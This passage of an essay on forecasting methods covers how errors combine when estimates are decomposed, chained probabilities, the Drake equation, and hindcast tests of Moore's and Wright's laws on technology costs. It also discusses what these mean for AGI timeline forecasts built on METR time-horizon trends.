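The rule works best when the errors are similar in size. If one of the six factors were typically off by a factor of 1,000 and the rest by a factor of 3, with independent errors, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 1,500. The five smaller errors could do little to offset the large one.

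We can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to split an estimate into parts. Multiplying six independent quantities, each typically off by a factor of 3, is better than guessing directly only if the direct guess is typically off by more than a factor of 15. If the errors in the six quantities have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the direct guess has to be off by more than a factor of 150.

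### From errors to dates

A large error in the estimated compute requirement causes only a small error in the arrival date, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the requirement. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, AGI arrives two years later if it needs 10³¹ FLOP rather than 10³⁰. Faster growth shrinks this difference, to one year if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

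An error in the growth rate matters more than an error of the same size in the requirement, because it rescales the whole wait. With a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and growth of half an order a year, the wait is 24 years. If growth is really one order a year, the wait is 12 years, and if it is a quarter of an order, the wait is 48. The forecaster would have to overestimate the requirement a millionfold for that error alone to make the true wait 12 years shorter than the estimate.

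Random fluctuations in yearly growth partly cancel out, but an error in the assumed trend compounds because it goes in the same direction every year. If a forecaster's growth factor is too low by a factor of 1.5 every year, the forecast will be too low by a factor of about 17,000 after 24 years. If growth instead fluctuates around the forecast by a factor of 1.5, independently each year, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of only about 7 after the same period.

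### Experiments on splitting a question into parts

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate a quantity better if they break it into parts, estimate each part and multiply the results, a method called decomposition. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group directly answered questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970, and the other answered the same questions split into parts. Splitting improved the answers, especially where people knew little about the subject. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) also found an improvement on similar questions.

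MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting an estimate into parts helps only with very large, uncertain numbers, which most people have no feel for. For example, Armstrong's own 1975 paper misprinted the 66.5 million cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed the 1988 results. They measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the correct answer by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1. On six questions with very large answers and wide disagreement among participants, direct estimates were typically off by a factor of 99, and estimates made by splitting the question into parts were off by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, splitting made estimates slightly worse, raising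 the typical error from 1.8 to 2.3. But they chose their cut-off for "large" partly because it divided the questions roughly evenly, and five of the 16 questions fell into neither group, so this pattern needed a fresh test.

For their own experiment, they recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to answer direct or split versions of ten questions, which produced 1,078 estimates.

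| Question | Direct estimates off by | Split estimates off by |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US each year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Athletic shoes made each year | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents each year | 93 | 1.9 |
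| Men's trousers made each year | 17 | 10 |
| World wheat production | 46 | 6.9 |

The last six questions have answers in the millions or billions, and splitting improved the estimates on five of them. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on these six as roughly twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about a factor of four, which is still large. Splitting made the estimates worse on three of the four questions with small answers.

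The size of the error in the direct estimate also predicts well whether splitting helps. Splitting improved the estimates on all five questions where direct estimates were off by more than a factor of 15, and worsened them on four of the other five. A worse direct estimate leaves more room for improvement, as the square-root rule implies.

Splitting a question into parts can make estimates worse. For the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed as much about each part as about the answer itself, so using the parts didn't help, and their errors weren't independent. The spread between the upper and lower quartiles of the estimates grew from a factor of 10 to about 140. For wheat, the parts were easier to estimate than the total, and the spread shrank from a factor of about 2,000 to about 8. Much of the gain from splitting therefore seems to come from replacing an unfamiliar number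 with more familiar ones, rather than from errors cancelling.

There is better evidence that random errors cancel. In two experiments, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* compared graduate business students' direct and split probability judgements on 32 general-knowledge questions. The split judgements were more accurate, and more consistent when the students answered the questions again, apparently because combining several judgements reduced the random error.

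A mistaken belief doesn't average out in this way. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) trained people to break a question into parts themselves. People learned to do this usefully, but wrong information about a fact in the calculation could seriously bias the result. A review of the method, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that estimates made by multiplying parts are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

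Splitting a question into parts also did little to make people realistic about their own accuracy. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who used split questions expected 33% to be that close, but 9% were.

The computation needed for AGI is certainly a large and unfamiliar number, so it looks like a good candidate for splitting into parts. Some parts of an AI forecast, such as the price of chips, are also easier to estimate than the date. But it isn't obvious that anyone can estimate the computation needed to learn a year-long task more reliably than they can guess the date directly. The participants in these experiments, by contrast, estimated quantities that anyone could look up in an almanac, and most had some experience of the parts.

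### Offsetting anchors in Bio Anchors

Cotra's report contains both kinds of error. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her highest and lowest anchors for the requirement cancel out. Alexander thinks the most plausible anchor is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, and writes that using only that anchor would barely change the result.

The weights he lists in his earlier account of the report support this. The six anchors' exponents have a weighted average of 33.2, and the medium-horizon anchor alone is 10³³ FLOP. At Cotra's long-run growth rate, the difference amounts to a little over half a year. Removing only the evolution anchor would lower the average exponent by about one and bring the date forward by about two and a half years, while removing only the human-lifetime anchor would delay it by nearly a year and a half.

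Cotra averaged her anchors instead of multiplying them, so this is not quite the cancellation that the square-root rule describes. If a forecaster puts similar weight on guesses above and below 10³³, the average will be close to 10³³ whatever the true requirement is, so the stability of the result is not evidence that it is correct.

The balance also depends on averaging the exponents rather than the FLOP figures themselves. The weighted average of the figures is about 10⁴⁰, nearly all of it from the evolution anchor. Cotra combined probability distributions and reported the median date, which a single very large number can't raise in this way.

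Her anchors also share inputs. The human-lifetime anchor and the three neural-network anchors together have 70% of the weight, and all four start from the same estimate of the brain's computing power. If that estimate is too high, they are all too high.

Alexander accepts that the individual anchors may have been inaccurate. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, which rules out a horizon of seconds. He doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. If so, Alexander thinks all three of Cotra's horizons were off by at least a factor of ten. He leaves open whether the average worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

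Her four growth rates, however, were all too low. That could be chance, since four independent errors would all fall in the same direction about one time in eight. But the rates probably have a common cause. When AI looks profitable, companies spend more, train for longer and hire more researchers to improve the algorithms. A forecaster who doesn't expect this boom will tend to underestimate all of these.

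Even if the errors had been independent, they would typically have cancelled only in part. Cotra's growth rate was too low by about 0.66 orders of magnitude a year, of which algorithms accounted for 0.36. If each of the four errors had kept its size but had an even chance of pointing either way, the total would still typically have been 0.41, because the algorithms error was too large for the other three to offset reliably.

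### Chains of probabilities

Some forecasters multiply probabilities instead of physical quantities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, listed ten steps that they considered necessary for AI that can do nearly any human task at a competitive price. They estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
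|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Engineers build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
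| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. This forecast is much more about when the technology will arrive than about whether it is possible, because the same paper gives a 41% chance by 2100, as Sanders points out.

The product is very sensitive to errors that all go in the same direction. The ten steps have an average probability (geometric mean) of about 58%, which gives a product of 0.4%. If the average were 79%, the product would be about 10%. Someone who is moderately too pessimistic at every step will therefore be far too pessimistic about the result.

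Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is Nate Silver, an election forecaster who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each, which comes to about 2%, and Trump won the nomination. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three objections: forecasters don't account for earlier successes when they judge later stages, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities, so that anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

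An example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that conditions favour a technology. If they do, each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 35% chance. Before any step has happened, each has an average chance of 57.5%, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.4%. But on these assumptions the chance that all ten succeed is about 5%, because nearly all the successes come from the favourable case. Once four steps have succeeded, conditions are almost certainly favourable, and the forecaster should give the fifth a 78% chance.

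The formula is therefore correct if the forecaster uses the right conditional probabilities. Kaufman had used them in a calculation about cryonics, which is freezing people in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the calculation an "egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw no other likely route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be higher. He conceded that it is hard to imagine fully how one's views would change after a series of surprising successes, and that this is a good reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he thinks breaking a problem into steps is better than guessing. Businesses do this when they estimate what share of a website's visitors will become customers, and he says those estimates do fairly well.

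Neither side has much evidence about how often the method fails. Yudkowsky gave two examples, and Kaufman's example depends on an outcome nobody knows yet. Businesses also have an advantage over anyone forecasting AGI, since they can measure how many customers complete each step and correct their estimates.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say that their probabilities are conditional. Replying to a commenter on their forecast, one of them agreed that AI progress, running costs and manufacturing are "massively correlated", and said that without the condition their estimate for chip production would be much lower than 46%. So they did consider correlation, though critics can still argue that the conditional probabilities are too low.

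A commenter on the forecast makes a more serious objection, that the list treats too many steps as necessary. The commenter compares this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. That chance is one half, but someone who required each quantity to be above its own average would get 1 in 32. Extra progress on algorithms, for example, can make up for expensive hardware. The arrival formula allows for this by multiplying computation by algorithmic efficiency, but a chain of separate thresholds does not.

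A reply on the paper's behalf denied that the paper made this mistake. The commenter had already withdrawn part of the criticism, because the paper does consider algorithms much more efficient than the brain when it estimates running costs. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI could transform the economy without passing every step, for instance by automating research before anyone builds cheap robots.

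The last five steps also include events that can delay AI, such as wars and depressions, but none that could speed it up, such as an international race or an investment boom. Another critic added three events that could speed it up, each with a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for transformative AI, and the result rose from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance for each event, it would be a little over 3%. The critic acknowledged that getting back on track would be harder if the technology were decades behind schedule. Even so, the estimate depends heavily on possibilities that the original calculation left out.

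Listing many ways an event could happen can make its estimated probability too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If a forecaster lists ten independent ways and gives each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. Splitting a question can therefore lower or raise the estimate, depending on whether the forecaster lists obstacles or ways the event could happen.

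### The Drake equation

Multiplying single best guesses also hides how uncertain the result is. The standard example is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. People often use it to argue that the galaxy should be full of civilisations, which raises the puzzle of why nobody has seen any, known as the Fermi paradox.

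*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates the problem with an invented example. Nine factors are multiplied to give the probability that a civilisation arises around a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations on average. The chance that it had none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

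If the calculation instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because the product is tiny when several factors happen to be small. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but only because a minority of galaxies are crowded, and the median is about nine. The errors in this example are independent, so independence alone doesn't make the product of best guesses reliable.

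The real equation has much wider uncertainties. Published estimates of the number of civilisations run from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues randomly combined published values for each factor and got a median of 100 civilisations, but also a 30% chance of fewer than one. Their own ranges gave an average of 27 million civilisations, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance of fewer than one.

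Much of this spread comes from one factor, how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues argue that scientists' uncertainty about it covers at least 200 orders of magnitude. Even if every other factor takes the most optimistic value in the literature, there is still a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation. Assuming less uncertainty about the origin of life gives a less dramatic result. Their main calculation also treats the factors as uncorrelated, though they tested two ways in which events in space could link them and found only a modest effect.

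The arrival formula can hide uncertainty in the same way. Suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and growth is equally likely to be a quarter, a half or one order of magnitude a year. A forecaster who uses only the middle value gets a wait of 24 years and sees no chance of arrival within 15. But the chance of arrival within 15 years is one in three, because the technology arrives in year 12 if growth is one order of magnitude a year. There is also a one in three chance that the wait will be 48 years.

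## Where results can be checked, do detailed models beat simple ones?

The arrival formula leaves out a lot, so a forecaster may want to add variables and equations. Nobody can check yet whether this improves forecasts of AGI, but researchers have compared simple and complex methods on sales, economic data and the costs of existing technologies, where they know the outcomes. Simple methods have usually done at least as well when records were short. Complex methods have won some large recent contests in which forecasters had far more data.

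### A review of 97 comparisons

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. The increase was similar for forecasts based on judgement, trend extension, causal models and combinations of several forecasts.

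Most of these forecasts covered short periods. They included weekly economic indicators, business and economic series up to 18 months ahead, and air traffic one to three years ahead. A few concerned new products, such as packaged consumer goods, but the forecasters had early sales or similar products to go by. The review therefore provides little evidence about forecasts several decades ahead.

Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it, however many variables it has. One of their examples is a model of US presidential elections that gives equal weight to 27 variables. Its errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical published model, which used fewer variables but estimated a separate weight for each. The arrival formula is simple by this definition, but so is a long checklist, so the 27% figure doesn't show that forecasters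 should use as few variables as possible.

Green and J. Scott Armstrong both advocate simple methods, and in their review they tell clients to accept forecasts only from simple, tested procedures. Armstrong also worked on the experiments on splitting a question into parts. The two decided for themselves which method in each study was the simple one, and they counted ties in its favour. Two researchers whose neural network work they included disagreed with their analysis of it. However, Green and Armstrong published their ratings, asked repeatedly for contrary evidence and described their estimate as crude. The direction of the result seems more trustworthy than the exact percentage.

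### The Makridakis competitions

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organised a series of contests called the M competitions. Entrants forecast the same time series, and the organisers score the forecasts against later values that the entrants haven't seen. Green and Armstrong's review covers the first three contests but was written before the last two.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
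| First, 1982 | Errors of the two simplest methods 34% lower than those of the complex methods |
| M2, 1993 | Errors of the simple methods 27% lower |
| M3, 2000 | Errors of the simple methods about 1% lower |
| M4, 2018 | Errors of the winning hybrid nearly 10% lower than the simple benchmark |
| M5, 2020 | Errors of the winning machine-learning method 22% lower than the best simple benchmark |

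The advantage of simple methods had almost disappeared by 2000. Green and Armstrong suggest that entrants had learned how hard simple methods are to beat, so more of them built on those methods and fewer submitted complex methods that had failed badly before.

M4 used 100,000 time series. Its winner, Slawek Smyl, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an average of past values that gives more weight to recent ones. The second-placed team used machine learning to weight the forecasts of several standard statistical methods. The six entries that relied on machine learning alone all did worse than the benchmark, a plain average of three kinds of exponential smoothing.

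In M5, entrants forecast four weeks of sales at ten Walmart stores from more than five years of daily records for about 3,000 products. Machine learning did much better here, and the leading teams relied heavily on methods that combine many decision trees.

These results contradict the earlier ones less than they appear to in the table. The first three rows compare groups of methods, while the last two compare the winner with a benchmark, and the best of thousands of entries will look good partly by luck. Of the 5,507 teams in M5, only 7.5% beat the best simple benchmark. Exponential smoothing would probably have served a company better than a team picked at random, but a company that could recognise the best teams in advance would have gained a lot from their more complex methods.

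It isn't clear whether these gains extend to technology forecasts. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technological trends, including some that used machine-learning hybrids. It concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to tell whether the hybrids are better than traditional methods.

### When an extra parameter helps

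A model that leaves out something important makes the same kind of mistake every time, which statisticians call bias. Adding a parameter can remove that bias, but the forecaster has to estimate the parameter from data, and the estimate will be somewhat wrong. The forecast improves only if the bias removed is larger than the estimation error added.

Suppose the logarithm of a product's cost falls by an average of μ a year, with a random shock of typical size K each year. One forecaster assumes that the cost won't change. Another estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it. If the shocks are independent, their average squared errors after τ years are:

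no change: τK² + τ²μ²

estimated trend: τK² + τ²K²/m

Future shocks add τK² to both forecasters' errors. The first also has a bias from ignoring the trend, and the second has an error from estimating it. Estimating the trend is better only if K²/m is smaller than μ², that is, if m is greater than (K/μ)².

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated μ and K for dozens of technologies. Putting three of their estimates into this rule gives very different answers:

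| Technology | Yearly fall, μ | Yearly shock, K | Yearly changes needed to justify a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | More than 16 |

A forecaster with ten years of data should use a trend for solar modules but assume a constant price for aluminium. The price of aluminium is in fact falling, but the simpler assumption of no change gives smaller forecast errors than a trend does.

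Adding a term for whether the fall in costs is speeding up is harder to justify, because the effect of any error in that term grows with the square of the forecast period, while the effect of an error in the trend grows only in proportion to it. A model can therefore match past data almost perfectly and still produce wild forecasts, a problem known as overfitting.

The same reasoning helps explain the mixed evidence on complexity. There have been few presidential elections, so a model that estimates a weight for each variable will get many of the weights wrong, while equal weights don't have to be estimated. In M5, the leading methods learned from thousands of related products at once, so they had a lot of data for each parameter.

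### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two formulas dominate forecasts of technology costs. Researchers now use the name Moore's law for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year, and not only for transistor counts:

cost after t years = cost now × e^(−μt)

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It links cost to the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

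cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)^(−w)

Each doubling of the total then cuts the cost by the same percentage. If w is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% with each doubling. People often explain this as learning by doing, although larger factories and more research may also contribute.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if production grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 10.6% a year under both laws. The forecasts differ once growth in production changes. If cumulative production then takes four years to double, Wright's law predicts a fall of only about 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%.

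*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with records of 10 to 39 years. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

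The more complicated formulas did worse. One that combined Moore's law with Wright's law fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of their final ranking. Production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so total production rose steadily with time, and their effects on cost couldn't be separated. Another formula combined total production with yearly production. Its errors grew faster with the forecast period than those of Wright's law, which Nagy and colleagues attribute to its extra parameter.

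The forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so how regular a technology's progress has been is a better guide to how far to trust its cost forecast than which formula was used.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 products and also found little difference between the two laws. They point out that Wright's law could do better if production fluctuated more, because the link between production and cost would then be easier to measure. Their hindcasts with Wright's law also used actual production figures for the years being forecast. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which adds another source of error.

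### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law on 53 technologies. They modelled each technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost equals the previous year's cost plus the average trend and a random shock. Each shock permanently shifts the path. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data.

The errors grew with the forecast period roughly as the formula for an estimated trend, τ + τ²/m, implies. For a 20-year forecast (τ = 20) based on five yearly changes (m = 5), the formula gives 20 + 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from misjudging the trend and one-fifth from later shocks. With 16 changes it gives 20 + 25, and the share from misjudging the trend falls to just over half. Farmer and Lafond's actual forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they tested in detail.

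The basic random walk made the forecasts look too accurate, because it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. It treated the shocks as independent, but a good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to account for this correlation. Their records were too short to estimate it reliably for each technology, so they used a single value for all of them, even though they doubted that the true value was the same for each. They expected this bias to do less harm than 53 unreliable estimates. They chose the value to match the observed errors, so the good fit afterwards is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be.

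Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies also made the method look better than it should. They started with 66 but removed 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the past couldn't have used later data to decide which technologies to leave out. The omission of nuclear power is important because its costs rose. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of those costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

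Even with a long record, the range of likely outcomes is wide. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to forecast the price of solar modules, which was 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8 in either direction and about a 5% chance that the price will be higher than in 2013.

Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Doyne Farmer co-authored all three hindcasting studies, and they share much of the same data, so they are best read as one careful research programme rather than three independent confirmations.

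### Simple models against experts

Expert forecasts of technology tend to be overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that actual costs and performance too often fall outside the ranges experts give.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' ranges with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies, checking both against actual costs in 2019. The simple models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies.

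Both groups underestimated progress. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that the central cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, whichever method produced them. It adds that no forecast looked more than ten years ahead and that the researchers warn against generalising from so few cases. The six technologies benefited from the same policies and market changes, so they provide fewer than six independent tests.

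This study shows that a simple model can beat expert judgement. It doesn't compare simple models with detailed ones, but we can make that comparison with forecasts of solar power.

### The price of solar power

Governments compare policies using large, detailed models of energy, the economy and the climate, in which many technologies compete for investment. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, while the actual fall was 15% a year.

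A forecaster could instead have extended the historical trend of about 10% a year. The table applies each rate for ten years:

| Forecast | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020, if 2010 is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the detailed models | 2.6% | 77 |
| Limit that no model reached | 6% | 54 |
| Historical trend | About 10% | 35 |
| Actual outcome | 15% | 20 |

The trend was still too pessimistic by a factor of about 1.8, but the average model was off by a factor of nearly four. The projections started from 2010 costs, but the teams published them in 2014, after part of the fall had happened. Way and colleagues also plotted the International Energy Agency's projections of solar electricity costs. Even those that assumed rapid technological progress were consistently well above the actual costs.

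Nagy and colleagues made a simple forecast by fitting Moore's law to data from 1977 to 2009. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Industrial systems typically cost two-thirds as much, which implies about 4 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the average for new large plants in 2020 at 5.7 cents, down from 38 cents in 2010. The simple forecast was somewhat too low, but it was much closer than the roughly 29 cents that a fall of 2.6% a year from 2010 would have produced.

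The accuracy of Nagy and colleagues' solar forecast depended on where the trend line started. Solar costs had risen above their long-run trend before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues expected costs to return to the old line, so their forecast allowed for a sharp early drop. Extending a 10% yearly fall from the 2010 cost of 38 cents gives about 13 cents in 2020, more than twice the actual figure. Both methods extrapolate a trend. The hindcasts favour starting from the latest cost, at least for short forecasts, but in this case starting from the long-run trend did better.

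The modellers call their results projections rather than forecasts because each depends on an assumed policy. But weak policy assumptions can't explain the gap, because Way and colleagues compared the outcome with projections that assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest progress.

The models failed because of limits their builders added, not simply because they had many parts. Many already contained Wright's law, but the builders also set minimum costs for solar power and limits on how fast countries could install it. Without such limits, the models tend to predict that cheap technologies will spread implausibly fast. But the builders had little evidence for the values they chose, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the minimum. All these limits made solar power look more expensive, so their errors added up instead of cancelling. The same models did better on fossil fuels,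 whose costs had no strong downward trend for a limit to block.

### Newer evidence

Batteries have followed a similar pattern. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) discusses a database of 1,100 expert forecasts relevant to electric trucks. Together, the forecasts implied that battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but prices reached that level in 2024. The same paper finds that costs have fallen by 28% with each doubling of total production, and recommends extending that trend to forecast future costs.

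Dates derived from Wright's law depend heavily on the production forecast, so a forecaster can know the cost curve almost exactly and still get the date wrong by decades. The paper forecasts a price of $27 in 2050, down from $100, which requires four doublings of cumulative production. At the paper's growth rate of 60% a year, four doublings take about six years, not 26, so the 2050 forecast seems to assume that growth will slow sharply.

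*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many of the cost projections used in detailed energy models are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. But these are two of the great successes of recent decades, and a forecaster who expected every promising energy technology to do as well would have been badly wrong about nuclear power.

Simple curves can also change slope. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit and finds that, starting around 2010, costs fell faster with each doubling of the total mass launched. It forecasts a drop from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040 if the mass launched keeps growing at its rate since 2010. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but a curve fitted only to data from before 2010 would have predicted a slower fall than the one that followed.

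### Technologies with no record

The tests of Moore's and Wright's laws support estimating the growth factor, g, in the arrival formula by extending a measured trend. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on data that included transistors, memory chips and hard drives, so it is reasonable to forecast the price of computation in the same way, with a wide range. The tests don't help to estimate the requirement, R.

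Even when the requirement is known, the date is uncertain. In 2013, Farmer and Lafond's method would have predicted that solar modules would reach 15 cents per watt in 2030. But a typical error in the predicted price is a factor of 2.8, which equals about ten years of progress if prices fall 10% a year. A faster decline would shorten that delay, but Farmer and Lafond found that costs which fall faster also tend to fluctuate more, which partly offsets the gain.

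The databases contain only products that somebody made and sold for years, so they can't show how often an expected technology fails to arrive. Wright's law also can't give a cost for something nobody has made, because the formula would require raising zero to a negative power.

When a technology has a short record, researchers have tried using data from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to vary between customers. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In checks on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but all three were established technologies with known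 outcomes.

With little data, even choosing a simple model takes judgement. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studies machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. A forecaster can assume that all manufacturers learn from one another or that each country or design has its own learning curve. These assumptions give substantially different cost forecasts even with the same percentage fall per doubling, and the records are too short to show which is right.

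AGI adds a further problem, because a cost curve tracks the price of something people already know how to make. In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, the cost of DNA sequencing falls by more than half each year. A medical researcher could extend that curve to estimate when a million genomes will be affordable, but not whether a million are enough to find the cause of a particular disease. Similarly, a forecaster can't estimate R for AGI from the price of computation, and one who adds detail to the model has no past arrivals of AGI from which to estimate the extra parameters.

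## What does added detail change in a forecast of AI timelines?

Forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to fit a model to. Their models differ greatly in size, even though they address nearly the same question: when will AI be able to do the work of the people who develop it? The simplest method extends METR's time-horizon trend and needs only a starting value, a doubling time and a threshold. A model that Thomas Kwa of METR published in February 2026 has 8 parameters, and the AI Futures Model of December 2025 has 33.

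### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR estimates a system's 50% time horizon from its results on tasks, mostly in programming, that take skilled people different lengths of time. It fits a curve to the system's success rate and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The arrival formula works here with the horizon as the scarce resource:

years to arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

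The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster uses. METR (2026) puts it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The longest horizon on its list was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Starting from that model and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the formula gives these dates:

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
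|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | Mid-2028 | Late 2027 | Early 2027 |
| One working year | Mid-2030 | Late 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 125 working years | Early 2034 | Mid-2031 | Late 2029 |

The 125-year horizon in the last row is close to what Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project required for the full automation of coding. Daniel Kokotajlo required three years. Both required success in 80% of attempts, which would make the dates later. One argument for such a long horizon is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, and that the people who set the times have about as much background knowledge as a new hire. A forecaster who thinks real projects are harder can raise the threshold, but no measurement shows by how much.

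Errors in the starting value matter less. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, which spans about two doublings, or six to fourteen months of progress depending on the trend. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks were the same. The new set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

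*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

That allows a rough test of the table's three trends. Astra came out about nine months after Opus 4.5. By then, the 196-day trend would have reached about 14 hours, the 131-day trend 24 hours and the 89-day trend 49 hours. If the working week is a 50% horizon, Astra's actual figure was about 40 hours, much closer to the fastest trend. The comparison isn't exact because the new measurements also include longer and more open-ended tasks.

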